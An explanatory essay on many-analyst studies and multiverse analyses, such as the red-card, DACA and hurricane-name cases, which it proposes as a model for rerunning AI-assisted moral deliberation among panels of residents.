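# Many-analysts and multiverse studies as a template for rerunning moral deliberation

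## Moral deliberation, AI advisers and the idea of a rerun

Many-analyst studies and multiverse analyses test how far a scientific result depends on the analyst's choices. In a many-analyst study, independent teams answer the same question with the same data, and the organisers compare their answers. In a multiverse analysis, one researcher runs all the defensible analyses of the data, or a large sample of them, and reports all the results. Both methods exist because competent analysts often reach different results from the same data, which a single published paper does not show.

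Moral deliberation may have the same problem. A group of people who think through a moral question with help from an AI system do so once and report one conclusion. As in the two scientific methods, one could repeat the deliberation with other people or another AI system and see how much the conclusions vary.

### One panel, one verdict

Suppose a health service has too little of a new drug and asks a panel of twelve residents whether younger patients should get it first. Here, a panel is a group of people who deliberate together on one question. The residents meet for a weekend with an adviser, meaning an AI system that informs, questions or counsels people thinking through a moral question. On Saturday the adviser explains how many years of life the drug would add at each age. Later the panel discusses seventy-year-old patients who have paid into the service all their lives. On Sunday nine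 of the twelve vote to put younger patients first.

The verdict may be a good one, but nobody can tell from that weekend how much of it came from the reasons and how much from the arrangements. If the panel had started with the seventy-year-olds, the figures on years of life might have struck people as a cold calculation instead of framing the whole discussion. Another adviser might have brought up disability, or asked each member to write down a view before hearing anyone else's. Four different members could have reversed the majority. Finding out would require a rerun, in which someone keeps the question fixed, changes the people, the adviser or the procedure, and goes through the deliberation again.

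The health service can revise its rule next year if it turns out badly. Some philosophers worry about moral choices that nobody could revise.

### The long reflection

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill, who write about the long-term future, have argued that humanity should go through a "long reflection" before it makes irreversible choices on a very large scale, such as how to settle other star systems. Ord presents his version in *The Precipice* (2020). In a passage that *For A Deep Reflection* quotes, he writes that once humanity is safe from permanent catastrophe it can "take our time to reflect upon what we truly desire". The reflection is the second of three phases in his strategy, which *What is existential security* quotes. Humanity first reaches existential security (a state in which the risk of such a catastrophe is low and stays low), then goes through the Long Reflection,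 and then achieves its potential.

MacAskill's reason is the record of past moral error. Aristotle was brilliant and morally serious, yet he defended slavery. MacAskill infers that people today probably hold views just as bad without noticing, and so should keep their options open. In a 2018 interview, Future of Life Institute's *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill*, he said of the question of where society ought to be heading that "the key thing is to punt it". Elsewhere that year he imagined ten billion people debating for 10,000 years.

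AI systems had a part in this from the start. In a passage of the same Future of Life Institute interview, reproduced in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), MacAskill proposed that AI systems do moral philosophy and supply arguments while people keep the judgment about right and wrong, or hand it over only gradually. AI's proposed role has since grown. *How long is the long reflection?* (Torges, 2026) reports that some thinkers now take seriously a reflection of weeks or months, because they expect AI to compress it along with everything else. Torges doubts this, arguing that AI can speed up learning but that changes in what people value still happen at a human pace. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) goes further, arguing that people should pass most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that revise their own values in response to moral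 argument.

MacAskill now expects people to trust AI advisers more and more, including on ethical dilemmas. He told the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours that a handful of companies currently decide how much discretion those advisers have and how they use it. In 2018 he hoped that very well-informed people with a vast amount of time would converge on the correct moral view, if there is one, and said that if they failed to converge, he would be more doubtful that there is one. Such agreement is evidence that a view is correct only if people reached it independently. If a billion people consult one adviser and end up agreeing, the adviser alone may explain their agreement.

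He has also become less hopeful about convergence. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, the research nonprofit where MacAskill works, compares moral reflection to walking. Two people who set off from the same spot and walk ten metres end up close together, but over a hundred miles a slight difference in direction leaves them far apart. The essay argues that any procedure for reflecting involves choices that no shared rule settles, including how much weight to give first intuitions against simplicity, which arguments count as persuasive, and how far from the starting point a person is willing to go. People may also pick advisers "trained in different ways, and with different personalities". The essay also describes a kind of rerun. With enough AI labour, each person could run billions of simulated reflections from different starting points and with different ways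 of reflecting.

The EA Forum wiki entry *Long reflection* records the objection that eliminating nearly all existential risk would itself require large, irreversible decisions, for example about global governance or cognitive enhancement, which are the decisions the plan was supposed to postpone. This seriously weakens the idea of a calm stage in which reflection comes first, but it does not weaken the case for checking particular deliberations. If the big choices come early, the people who make them will have less time, and a verdict that depended on the order of the agenda would be just as hard to undo.

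### What kind of adviser

Philosophers disagree about what a moral adviser should do. *AI as IA* (2025) describes two designs. Giubilini and Savulescu proposed an adviser that starts from the user's own stated values and works out what they imply, using far more information than a person could handle. Lara and Deckers preferred a Socratic partner that prompts the user to think harder. The paper also raises the possibility that people will consult several advisers with different goals and weigh them against each other, as they now do with human experts.

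A third design targets deep moral disagreement. *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements* (2026) presents CONSIDER, a prototype that aims to help users clarify their own values and understand how a disagreement is structured. Its developers say they still need experiments to test whether it does. The choice between such designs probably affects the verdict as well as the experience, since *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that chatbots can shift moral judgments.

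### One analysis among many

Scientists have a better-developed version of this worry. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland (2026) explain that a single analyst or team usually analyses the data, and the paper presents a conclusion from one path of analysis, sometimes with a few extra checks. Peer reviewers ask whether that path meets the standards of the field, but they do not systematically ask whether another justifiable path would have led to a different result.

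Readers need some statistical vocabulary to follow the studies, and one invented example will illustrate all of it. In it, 200 pupils receive extra tutoring in mathematics, 200 others do not, and all of them take the same test.

- Fork: a point in an analysis or argument where two or more options are defensible. The analyst can drop pupils who missed half the tutoring sessions, or keep them.
- Specification: one complete path through the forks. Keep every pupil, adjust for last year's marks, compare the two averages.
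- Estimand: the exact quantity that an analysis is meant to estimate. "The average gain among pupils who were offered tutoring" and "the average gain among pupils who attended" are different estimands, though both answer the question "does tutoring work?"
- Effect size: how large a difference is, often on a scale that allows comparison between studies. If tutored pupils score 3 points higher and marks have a standard deviation (a measure of their typical distance from the average) of 15, the effect size known as Cohen's d is 3/15 = 0.2.
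- Standard error: how much an estimate would typically vary if researchers drew new samples of the same size. With 200 pupils in each group it is about 1.5 points here.
- p-value: the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. A gain of 3 points lies two standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value of about 0.046. By convention, researchers call a result below 0.05 "statistically significant".
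- Interquartile range: the distance between the 25th and the 75th percentile of a set of results. If five teams estimate gains of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 9 points, it runs from 2 to 4 and so equals 2. The outlying 9 has no influence.

The standard error and the p-value concern only the variation between samples of pupils. A reader who sees "3 points, standard error 1.5" learns how much the estimate might change with 400 different pupils, but not how much it might change if another analyst had decided how to handle missed sessions and last year's marks.

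### The garden of forking paths

The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken gave the best-known account of why this matters. Critics of psychology had complained about "fishing", in which a researcher runs test after test and reports the best one. If there is no effect and someone runs 20 independent tests, the chance that at least one has a p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Gelman and Loken (2013) argued in *The garden of forking paths* that researchers can have the same problem with a single test.

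In Gelman and Loken's notation, y is the data, T is the test statistic and φ is the set of choices about how to analyse the data. A researcher who fixes φ in advance, in a public plan, computes T(y; φ). A researcher who fishes computes T for many values of φ and reports the best result. They think most researchers do something in between, computing one test, T(y; φ(y)), in which the choices depend on the data. These researchers haven't fished, but with different data they would have made different and equally reasonable choices, and the p-value is not adjusted for this.

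Their example is a study of whether Democrats and Republicans perform differently on a mathematics test when its problems concern health care or the military. Finding the expected pattern only among men would fit the theory, because men may be more ideological, but so would finding it only among women, because women may be more sensitive to context. The researcher must also decide where on a seven-point scale a Democrat begins and what to do with independents. A single verbal hypothesis therefore corresponds to many statistical hypotheses.

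Gelman and Loken's *The Statistical Crisis in Science* (American Scientist, 2014), a revision of their earlier paper, compares two psychology articles from the same journal and year. One linked the menstrual cycle to wearing red or pink, the other to voting. Both teams compared women near ovulation with women at other points in the cycle, but they excluded different participants and counted different days as fertile. One reported an effect across all women, the other a contrast between single and married women. Each found its chosen comparison statistically significant, and neither had registered its choices beforehand.

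Gelman and Loken argue that researchers can fairly be criticised for analyses they never ran, though they concede that this looks odd. They reason that a p-value is already a claim about data that nobody collected, so anyone who reports one has to accept questions about what they would have done with such data. They add that having many possible analyses does little harm when real differences are large, samples are big and measurements are precise.

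Because researchers make their choices implicitly, "whatever route you take seems predetermined". This is the observation that carries over most easily to moral deliberation. The twelve residents in the drug case would probably say the same of their weekend, that each step followed from the one before and that they don't remember choosing between alternatives.

### Two ways of seeing the other paths

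A many-analyst study recruits people to find the alternatives. Aczel and colleagues gave the data from 100 published studies to 457 analysts, at least five for each study, and asked them to test one claim by whatever method they judged best. The advantage is that organisers observe choices that trained people actually make, including ways of reading the question that no organiser would have predicted. But teams differ in many decisions at once, so it is hard to trace a gap between two results to any one of them, and a handful of analysts cannot show the full range of defensible answers. Aczel and colleagues add that their analysts had seen the original study, which may have anchored some of them, while others may have been keen to find something different. Nor can the method reveal a habit that everyone in a field shares.

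In a multiverse analysis, the author lists the forks, names the defensible options at each, and has a computer run the combinations. Ten forks with two options each give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 specifications. Since the author can change one fork and leave the others alone, the analysis can show which choice moves the result and by how much, which a comparison between teams rarely allows. But the analysis covers only the forks and options the author thought of. It may also include combinations that no sensible analyst would pick, and a plain count of results gives those the same weight as the rest.

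Both designs have a counterpart in the drug case. An organiser could recruit thirty panels and let each choose its own adviser and agenda, or cross three advisers with two orders of topics and two voting rules to make twelve versions of the same weekend. Analysts can reuse the same data, but people remember the last discussion, so each version would need a fresh panel, and the people would then change along with the procedure.

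Nobody appears to have rerun moral deliberation in full in either of these ways, by giving one moral question to many panels with more than one adviser and reporting the whole spread of conclusions. The nearest thing may be the experiment in *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025), in which learners discussed moral dilemmas with AI teammates whose persona varied from group to group. Few participants changed their decision, and their initial stance predicted the changes better than the persona did. The personas did affect how participants justified their decisions afterwards. This suggests that changing the people on a panel would alter its verdict more than changing the adviser's manner. But the AI teammates were built for moral education, and changing a persona is a much smaller change than using an adviser with different training.

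## The red-card study and the vague question

The best-known many-analyst study is about football. A red card sends a player off for the rest of the match and leaves his team one player short. Whether a foul deserves one is often a judgement call, so prejudice could affect the decision. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues gave 29 teams, with 61 analysts in total, the same records and asked whether referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. The teams' estimates ranged from slightly lower odds for dark-skinned players to nearly triple the odds.

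### The records and the teams

The organisers obtained data on the 2,053 men who played in the top divisions of England, France, Germany and Spain in the 2012–13 season, and on the 3,147 referees those men had met in their careers up to June 2014. Each of the 146,028 rows covered one player and one referee, and recorded how many matches they had shared and the cards the player had received. Two raters who did not know the research question scored the skin tone of 1,586 players from photographs, and the organisers later rescaled the scores to run from 0 (very light) to 1 (very dark). The data also included each player's height, weight, position, age, club and league. Club and league were a weak point because they were recorded only as of the time of data collection, while the red cards came from whole careers.

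The organisers recruited through Twitter, academic blogs and word of mouth. Of the 33 teams that submitted a first analysis, 29 stayed to the end. Most analysts had a doctorate, and they came from fields as different as economics and linguistics.

The project took 20 months. Team leaders first rated how likely they thought it was that referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Each team then analysed the data alone and reported its method and result. The organisers circulated only the methods, so that teams could criticise one another's approaches without knowing the results. Each team received comments from about five others on average, and could then revise its analysis before submitting a final report. After that, everyone saw all the results and argued about them by email.

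The participants argued over whether to adjust for club and league. A team leader noticed that doing so seemed to explain why some teams had found no significant effect. The organisers asked the ten teams that had made this adjustment to rerun their models without it, but let each team choose which version to keep. Daniel Molden, a co-author, strongly disagreed. He pointed out that some 150 to 200 players per league move every year, and he considered it a plain mistake to use one season's club for a whole career. So the participants disagreed about which analytic choices had two defensible options, as well as about which option to take.

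### What the teams found

The organisers expressed every result as an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. An odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in another, so a value of 1 means no difference. Suppose players with very light skin get a red card in 4 of every 1,000 matches, which gives odds of 4/996. An odds ratio of 1.31 would then mean that players with very dark skin get one in about 5.2 of every 1,000 matches, or about one extra red card per 800 matches.

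The estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant positive effect, nine found no significant effect, and none found a significant negative effect.

The full range of estimates exaggerates the disagreement between teams. The middle half lies between 1.21 and 1.39, while the two highest, 2.88 and 2.93, are far from the rest. The higher of these is also very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values that fit the data reasonably well) from 0.11 to 78.66. Teams that agreed on the size of the effect could still differ on its significance. Two teams estimated 1.28, but one had an interval from 1.04 to 1.57 and the other had an interval from 0.77 to 2.13, which includes 1, the value for no effect.

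The teams used 21 different sets of covariates, the variables an analyst adjusts for to compare like with like. Every team accounted for the number of matches, but player position was the only other covariate that more than half used. They also used different statistical models, from simple linear regression to Bayesian clustering.

Silberzahn and colleagues checked whether prior belief, expertise or the peer-rated quality of the analysis explained the spread. Analysts might find what they expect, but the correlation between a team leader's opinion at the start and the team's final estimate was only 0.14. The correlation with the leader's opinion at the end was 0.41, which suggests that the results influenced opinions more than the reverse. Expertise also explained little. The nine teams with the strongest statistical credentials had a median estimate of 1.39, against 1.30 for the others,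 and their estimates were just as spread out. Teams whose methods their peers rated highly had a median of 1.31, against 1.28 for teams with lower ratings. With only 29 teams, these checks are weak. The interval for the correlation of 0.14 runs from −0.25 to 0.49, so prior belief may still have had a moderate influence. But trusting only the experts or only the well-reviewed analyses would not have narrowed the range of answers.

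The teams also had little reason to hunt for a significant result, since they knew the organisers would publish every analysis. Registering plans in advance would address Gelman and Loken's concern, but it would not have helped here, because the 29 teams would have registered plans that differed in the same ways.

### Several questions in one sentence

In the final survey, 78% of the analysts agreed that the effect was positive and its cause unknown. Their agreement that referee bias was the likely cause averaged only 3.4 on a seven-point scale. The organisers had asked whether dark-skinned players get more red cards, but had not specified whether they wanted to know about bias.

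The sociologists Katrin Auspurg and Josef Brüderl of LMU Munich made this the core of their criticism in 2021. They read the teams' reports and found at least four interpretations of the question. Some teams compared how often dark-skinned and light-skinned players get red cards, which calls for no covariates. Most asked about discrimination, meaning whether a referee treats two players differently when they are alike in everything relevant except skin tone. Others looked for the model that best predicts red cards and checked whether skin tone belonged in it. Still others explored unusual techniques to add variety to the pool of results.

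The difference between the plain comparison and the discrimination question shows up in the equations. Write X for skin tone, Y for red cards and ε for random error. The plain comparison estimates β in

Y = α + βX + ε

while the discrimination question requires β* in

Y = α* + β*X + γW + δZ + ε

Here Z stands for mediators, which are routes other than bias that could link skin tone to red cards. W stands for other characteristics that differ between the groups, such as age. For example, if dark-skinned players more often played in defence and defenders got more red cards, β would include the resulting difference in red cards and β* would not. β and β* are different estimands, so two competent teams could report different numbers without disagreeing.

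The choice of question also determines which covariates a team should leave out. Auspurg and Brüderl argue that nobody studying discrimination should adjust for goals scored, because a player who is sent off has less time to score. Goals are then partly a result of red cards, and adjusting for goals distorts the estimate. Six of the 29 teams made this adjustment.

Auspurg and Brüderl wanted to sort the teams by question and compare the spread within each group, but most reports were too unclear, so they ran a multiverse analysis of the discrimination question instead. They either left out each of age, height and weight or included it as a straight line or a curve. They also had three options for position, three for club or country, and two for the share of matches won (included or left out), which makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 486 specifications.

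The median odds ratio was 1.28, close to the original 1.31. The standard deviation was 0.06, compared with 0.45 for the 29 teams. All 486 estimates were above 1, and 68% were statistically significant. Auspurg and Brüderl also identified ten of the original teams that had clearly studied discrimination, and those teams' estimates had a standard deviation of 0.10. They concluded that a precise question and careful reasoning about causes can give consistent answers.

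The comparison of 0.06 with 0.45 makes Auspurg and Brüderl's case look stronger than it is, because the two outlying teams account for much of the larger figure. Without them, the standard deviation of the other 27 estimates is about 0.18. A bigger problem is that some of the 486 specifications have no covariates, so they treat the question as a plain comparison, and their estimates fall in the same narrow range as the rest. The two most natural readings of the question therefore give nearly the same number in these data. The wide spread must have come largely from elsewhere, such as adjustments that distort the estimate and the unusual methods of the exploring teams. Auspurg and Brüderl also concede that their computer runs leave out coding errors and differences in how people prepare data.

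They warned that even a weak unmeasured factor could make their effect statistically insignificant. By their calculation, a correlation of 0.1 with skin tone and about 0.05 with red cards would be enough. Minutes played could be such a factor, because the data include matches played but not time on the pitch. They thought it fairly likely that better data would show no bias. Hundreds of specifications can agree and all be wrong if they omit the same variable.

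Others have also criticized the red-card question as vague. Kummerfeld and Jones (2023), in *One data set, many analysts*, ask which players it covers, whether to adjust for the referee's experience or skin tone, and what counts as dark skin in different places. Rohrer, Davey Smith and Munafò (2025), in *What can be learned when multiple analysts arrive at different estimates*, repeat the criticism while discussing a study of marriage and heart disease. In that study, *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease*, Kowall and colleagues (2025) found that their analysts had also pursued different estimands. "The effect of marriage" could mean the effect of the wedding or the cumulative effect of years of shared responsibilities, and unmarried couples who live together might or might not count as married.

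Auspurg and Brüderl do not reject many-analyst studies. According to LMU Munich's *Toward a more credible assessment of the credibility of science*, they have since published recommendations on how to run them well.

### Fixing the question by experiment

Huntington-Klein and Portner (2025) tested the criticism directly in *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics* by having 146 teams answer the same question three times, with less freedom each time.

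The question concerned Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA), a US programme that began in 2012. It allowed some undocumented immigrants who had arrived as children to work legally for two years at a time without fear of deportation. Teams had to use a large annual survey of US households to estimate how much eligibility changed the probability that a person born in Mexico worked at least 35 hours a week in 2013–2016.

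Teams could choose their own approach in Task 1, but the organisers set the research design in Task 2. Teams had to compare eligible people aged 26 to 30 in June 2012 with people aged 31 to 35 who would have qualified if they had been younger. The estimate was the change in full-time work in the younger group minus the change in the older group. In Task 3 the organisers kept this design and supplied a cleaned data set with the members of each group already marked.

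| | What the organisers fixed | Interquartile range of estimates | Median estimate | Interquartile range of sample sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | The question and the survey | 3.1 points | 2.6 points | 295,187 |
| Task 2 | Also the research design | 4.0 points | 3.4 points | 29,144 |
| Task 3 | Also the cleaned data | 2.4 points | 5.1 points | about 0 |

The estimates are in percentage points, and those with smaller standard errors count for more.

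In Task 1, some teams compared eligible immigrants with nearly everyone in the survey, and the largest sample had more than 29 million people. As the organisers expected, most of the differences in sample size disappeared once they defined the groups.

But the spread of the estimates rose in Task 2, partly because many teams did not follow the instructions exactly. Some used "16 or younger" as the age of arrival where the rule said "under 16". Others forgot to exclude citizens, and a few seem to have misread a survey code and selected non-veterans instead of veterans. Only a minority matched every criterion for the eligible group. Those teams tended to get larger estimates, close to those nearly every team got in Task 3, while many of the others stayed near their Task 1 results. The estimates therefore clustered around two values, which widened the interquartile range. Huntington-Klein and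 Portner had not planned this analysis in advance, and they say it explains only part of the pattern.

The spread fell to 2.4 points with cleaned data, but the drop was not statistically significant. Extreme results also remained, and even in Task 3 one team reported that eligibility had cut full-time work by 81 percentage points.

This only partly supports the criticism of the red-card study. The DACA question named a population, an outcome and a period, which made it much more precise than the football question, yet the interquartile range in Task 1 was still larger than the median estimate. Much of the remaining disagreement seems to come from how people turn a definition into a data set. The experiment cannot cleanly separate the causes, though. Practice may have contributed to the changes, since no group repeated the task without new restrictions. The organisers had also accidentally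 left one eligibility rule, about schooling or military service, out of the Task 1 instructions.

Fixing the design and the data also nearly doubled the median estimate between Task 1 and Task 3. The teams' estimates ended up closer together, but the number they clustered around depended on the organisers' choice of comparison group.

The experiment also tested peer review. After each task the organisers randomly assigned two thirds of the researchers to pairs who reviewed each other's work, and left the rest without review. Review had no detectable effect on the spread of estimates in the next task. Pairs who had reviewed each other after Task 1 did move closer together in Task 2, but after Task 2 the unreviewed researchers converged more. Researchers didn't have to satisfy their reviewers, and fewer than 30 revised their work after any task, so the process was more like seminar comments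 than journal review.

### What a moral rerun holds fixed

"Is X permissible?" can also be ambiguous. It may mean "Does doing X break a duty?", "Would someone who did X deserve blame?" or "May an institution adopt X as a general rule?" People can consistently answer yes to one and no to another.

In the drug case, one panel might understand "younger patients first" as a strict rule, so that no older patient gets the drug until every younger one has had it. Another might understand it as a tie-breaker between equally ill patients. If the first panel votes nine to three against and the second nine to three in favour, an organiser who counts verdicts will report a sharp disagreement, even though the panels may agree about every case. The organiser could just as easily report agreement when both panels vote yes to rules that would treat the same patient differently.

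The organiser of a rerun therefore has to decide what stays the same. They can fix only the wording and let each panel interpret it. The spread then includes differences of interpretation, which is useful if real panels will receive equally loose questions. Or they can fix the question itself by specifying which patients the rule covers, what it would replace (a lottery, say, or treating the sickest first), and whether the panel is judging what the service may do or what it must do. Differences between panels are then better evidence about their reasons, members and advisers. But the DACA results suggest that such precision has a drawback. An organiser who specifies a tie-breaker has already ruled out the strict rule, and some residents may think the choice between the two was the moral problem.

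The adviser makes this harder, because a panel that hears first about years of life may discuss how much weight age should have, while one that hears first about lifelong contributions may discuss whether age should count at all. Swapping the advisers would then change the question the panel discusses as well as its answer, even though the wording on the residents' sheet stays the same.

Written instructions will probably not stop residents from answering different questions, given how many trained economists departed from an exact definition in Task 2. Each resident could write down, just before the vote, the question they think they are answering, which would take little effort. The organiser could then compare verdicts among residents who had answered the same question. Auspurg and Brüderl could not do this for the football teams, because most of the teams had not written down their question.

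## Multiverse and specification-curve analysis

Auspurg and Brüderl's multiverse analysis of the football data used a method that two groups had developed a few years earlier. Steegen et al. (2016) named it multiverse analysis. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015) contributed a standard plot and a statistical test in their working paper *Specification Curve*.

### The method step by step

1. List the forks between the question and a number.
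2. List the defensible options at each fork. Simonsohn and colleagues admit a specification only if it fits the theory, is statistically valid and does not duplicate another.
3. Combine the options in every possible way, and remove combinations that contradict themselves.
4. Run all the remaining specifications, or a random sample of a few thousand if there are too many.
5. Plot the estimates from smallest to largest, and mark under each one the options that produced it. This plot is the specification curve.
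6. Compare the results across the options at each fork to find out which forks move them.
7. Test the whole curve. Make many copies of the data in which the effect is absent, run all the specifications on each copy, and count how often a copy gives a curve as striking as the real one.

The tutoring trial, with new invented numbers, can illustrate the first six steps. Of the 200 tutored pupils, 50 missed at least half their sessions, and some pupils in both groups did not finish the test. The analyst can keep or drop the 50 poor attenders, ignore last year's marks or adjust for them, and handle unfinished tests in one of three ways. That makes 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 specifications, with these estimated gains in points:

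| Poor attenders | Last year's marks | Blank answers count as wrong | Score only the questions attempted | Leave out unfinished tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | Ignore | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Keep | Adjust | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Drop | Ignore | 3.9 | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| Drop | Adjust | 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.6 |

The six estimates that include the poor attenders range from 0.9 to 1.6 points, and the six that drop them range from 3.1 to 4.5. Dropping the poor attenders raises the average estimate from 1.25 to 3.78, while the other two forks move it by only about half a point each. The standard errors are between 1.2 and 1.6 points, so only the six higher estimates are statistically significant.

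The median is 2.35 points, a figure that no specification produced. The plot is more useful because it shows that the estimates depend on how analysts handle attendance, which gives them a specific point to argue about. The higher estimates may partly measure keenness, because pupils who keep attending are probably keener than those who don't, and the untutored group still contains both kinds.

### Fertility, religion and votes

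Steegen et al. tried the method on a paper by Durante, Rae and Griskevicius about the menstrual cycle and voting, which Gelman and Loken had criticised. Durante, Rae and Griskevicius reported that single women were less religious and more inclined to vote for Barack Obama if they were in the fertile part of their cycle, and that women in committed relationships showed the opposite pattern. Their two studies had 275 and 502 participants.

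Steegen et al. identified five choices in preparing the data: which days count as fertile (five options), how to predict the next period (two options in the first study, three in the second), who counts as single (three), whether to exclude women with irregular cycles (three), and whether to exclude women who were unsure of their dates (two). Where possible, they took the alternatives from other papers by Durante and her collaborators, who would therefore have trouble calling them unreasonable. Excluding combinations that mixed two ways of working out cycle length left 120 of 180 for the first study and 210 of 270 for the second.

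In the first study, the published p-value for religiosity was 0.012, but only 7 of the 120 specifications gave a value below 0.05. In the second study, the share of specifications that gave a significant result was 42% for religiosity, 49% for social attitudes, 46% for voting and 57% for campaign donations.

Much of this variation came from how one survey answer was classified. Durante's team counted women who said they were "dating or involved with only one partner" as single. For social attitudes, this classification nearly always gave a significant result, while counting these women as being in a relationship never did.

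Steegen et al. advise researchers to "deflate" a multiverse by improving their measurements and theory. A clearer survey answer would have removed the choice about how to classify relationships, leaving 40 and 70 combinations. They add that registering a plan in advance would not remove such choices.

### Hurricane names and the joint test

In 2014 Jung and colleagues reported that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people, and suggested that people take fewer precautions because such names seem less threatening. Critics then published four letters in the same journal, objecting to the inclusion of the deadliest storms or to the treatment of storm damage.

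Simonsohn and colleagues identified five analytic choices, including which storms to leave out and whether to rate names' femininity on a scale or sort them into male and female, which gave 1,728 specifications. The estimates ranged from one fewer death to twelve more for a hurricane with a feminine name. Of these estimates, 1,704 had the predicted sign, but only 37 were statistically significant.

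Agreement on the sign in 1,704 of 1,728 specifications does not appear to be strong support for an effect when the specifications are tested jointly. Simonsohn and colleagues shuffled the names among the hurricanes, which breaks any link between names and deaths and leaves the rest of the data unchanged. They did this 500 times and ran all 1,728 specifications on each shuffled dataset. Specifications that share the same data tend to land on the same side of zero, so near-unanimity is fairly common even when there is no effect (p = 0.156). In 425 of the 500 shuffled datasets, at least 37 specifications were significant, the number found in the real data, which gives a p-value of 425/500 = 0.85.

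They also applied the method to an experiment in which researchers sent employers invented CVs with distinctively Black names or other names. The last column gives the joint test on the number of significant results.

| Published claim | Specifications | With the predicted sign | Significant | Joint p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminine hurricane names lead to more deaths | 1,728 | 1,704 | 37 | 0.85 |
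| Applicants with Black names get fewer callbacks | 90 | 90 | 85 | below 0.002 |
| Applicants with Black names gain less from a better CV | 90 | 79 | 13 | 0.162 |

The shuffling test assumes that any hurricane could have received any name, which is only roughly true because until 1979 all Atlantic hurricanes had names of one gender. The test does work well even when the statistical model is wrong. In *Specification Curve Analysis*, the published version of the method, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2020) simulated data with no effect and analysed them with a model that made a false assumption about their distribution. Single regressions found a significant effect more than 40% of the time, but the joint test did so only about 5% of the time, which is the intended rate.

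### Padding the list

In 2015 Patel, Burford and Ioannidis proposed a related measure called vibration of effects. They took several predictors of death from any cause, modeled each one with every combination of 13 covariates (2¹³ = 8,192 models), and recorded how much the estimates and p-values varied. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, object that large variation is expected here. Diabetes, for example, may be a mediator between the predictor and death, or a common cause of both. Adjusting for a mediator changes which effect is being estimated, and failing to adjust for a common cause biases the estimate, but neither means that the finding is fragile.

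Del Giudice and Gangestad complain more broadly that authors treat options as interchangeable without checking, which makes the number of combinations grow rapidly. Suppose a multiverse has five forks with two options each, and one option at each fork is clearly better. Only 1 of the 32 specifications, about 3%, makes the better choice at every fork. With three options at each fork, the share falls to 1 in 243, or 0.4%.

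They demonstrated the danger with simulated data on 300 people, in which inflammation raised depression by 0.20 on a standardised scale. Nineteen ways of measuring inflammation, 16 sets of covariates and four rules for extreme values gave 1,216 specifications. The median estimate was 0.01 and only 27% were significant, some of them in the wrong direction, so a reader would have concluded that there was no effect.

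Del Giudice and Gangestad then removed the options with a known flaw, such as measures based on a single blood marker. It was still unclear whether fatigue is a consequence of both inflammation and depression or a step between them, so they ran a separate multiverse of six specifications for each possibility. If fatigue is a consequence of both, as it was in the simulation, the analyst should not adjust for it. The six estimates without adjustment lay between 0.14 and 0.16, and all were significant. If fatigue is a step between them, the analyst should adjust for it. The estimates with adjustment lay between −0.04 and 0.01. In a real study, researchers would not know which set to believe, but they could see that the result depended on the role of fatigue.

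A count of results also depends on how finely the author divides the options. In the tutoring example, the author could replace "drop pupils who missed half the sessions" with three cut-offs, at a half, a third and a quarter. If each gives similar estimates, 18 of what are now 24 specifications are significant, and the significant share has risen from half to three quarters without any new evidence. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman (2026), in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, warn of an "illusion of probability", in which readers assume that the most frequent result is the most likely to be true.

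Two teams disagreed about teenagers and screens after using the same method on the same data. Orben and Przybylski ran a specification curve on three data sets and concluded that any link between digital technology and teenagers' well-being is small. Twenge and colleagues questioned some of their choices, ran their own curve, and found a substantial negative link between social media use and well-being among girls. Del Giudice and Gangestad also criticized the first curve, because it included more than 15,000 measures of well-being that used only a few questions from longer questionnaires. They estimate that in one 25-item questionnaire, only about 14% of the variation in a single item is signal, compared with 80% for the whole questionnaire.

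### The replies

Simonsohn and colleagues concede that experts will draw up different lists of valid analyses, and say that the method does not try to prevent this. A specification curve helps to separate disagreements about which analyses are valid from those that arise because two researchers reported different analyses from nearly the same valid set. The hurricane dispute seemed to be about validity, but readers did not need to decide who was right about the damage, because even with the original authors' choice of storms and treatment of damage, changing almost any other arbitrary decision made the effect non-significant.

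Steegen et al. accept that listing options is subjective, and reply that reporting one arbitrary combination misleads readers much more.

Another defence is that the method has several uses, which need different lists of analyses. Rohrer and colleagues think that someone criticising a published study should include whatever its authors might plausibly have done, even if that mixes estimands, but that someone trying to answer the original question should not. Gelman, who helped invent multiverse analysis, seems to have had criticism in mind. In a blog post about the paper, *What a multiverse good for anyway?* (2026), Hullman recalls him saying that its inventors had not expected people to start doing it.

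These replies leave open who should decide what goes on the list. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) describes a proposal by Heyman and colleagues to ask independent raters which options are equivalent. The paper also points out the opposite risk, that a list fixed in advance will miss real forks. In one collection of analyses by AI agents, about a third of 1,120 recorded decisions fitted no category on a preset list. The paper's own system builds the list from the code that analysts wrote.

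### Ten published papers

In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) ran a pilot with 150 AI agents, then used a smaller team of agents to assess ten papers from a leading management journal. One agent lists the analytic decisions in a paper and the options for each. Before any estimate exists, a second agent rates each option as valid, questionable or invalid and chooses the significance test. A third agent then writes the program that runs the specifications, and a fourth checks it.

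Across the ten papers, the agents listed 1,857 options and rated 281 of them invalid. They then combined options at the four to eight most important forks in each paper and ran 1,755 specifications in total. Each paper took the agents two to five hours and cost $28 to $96, with a median of $56.

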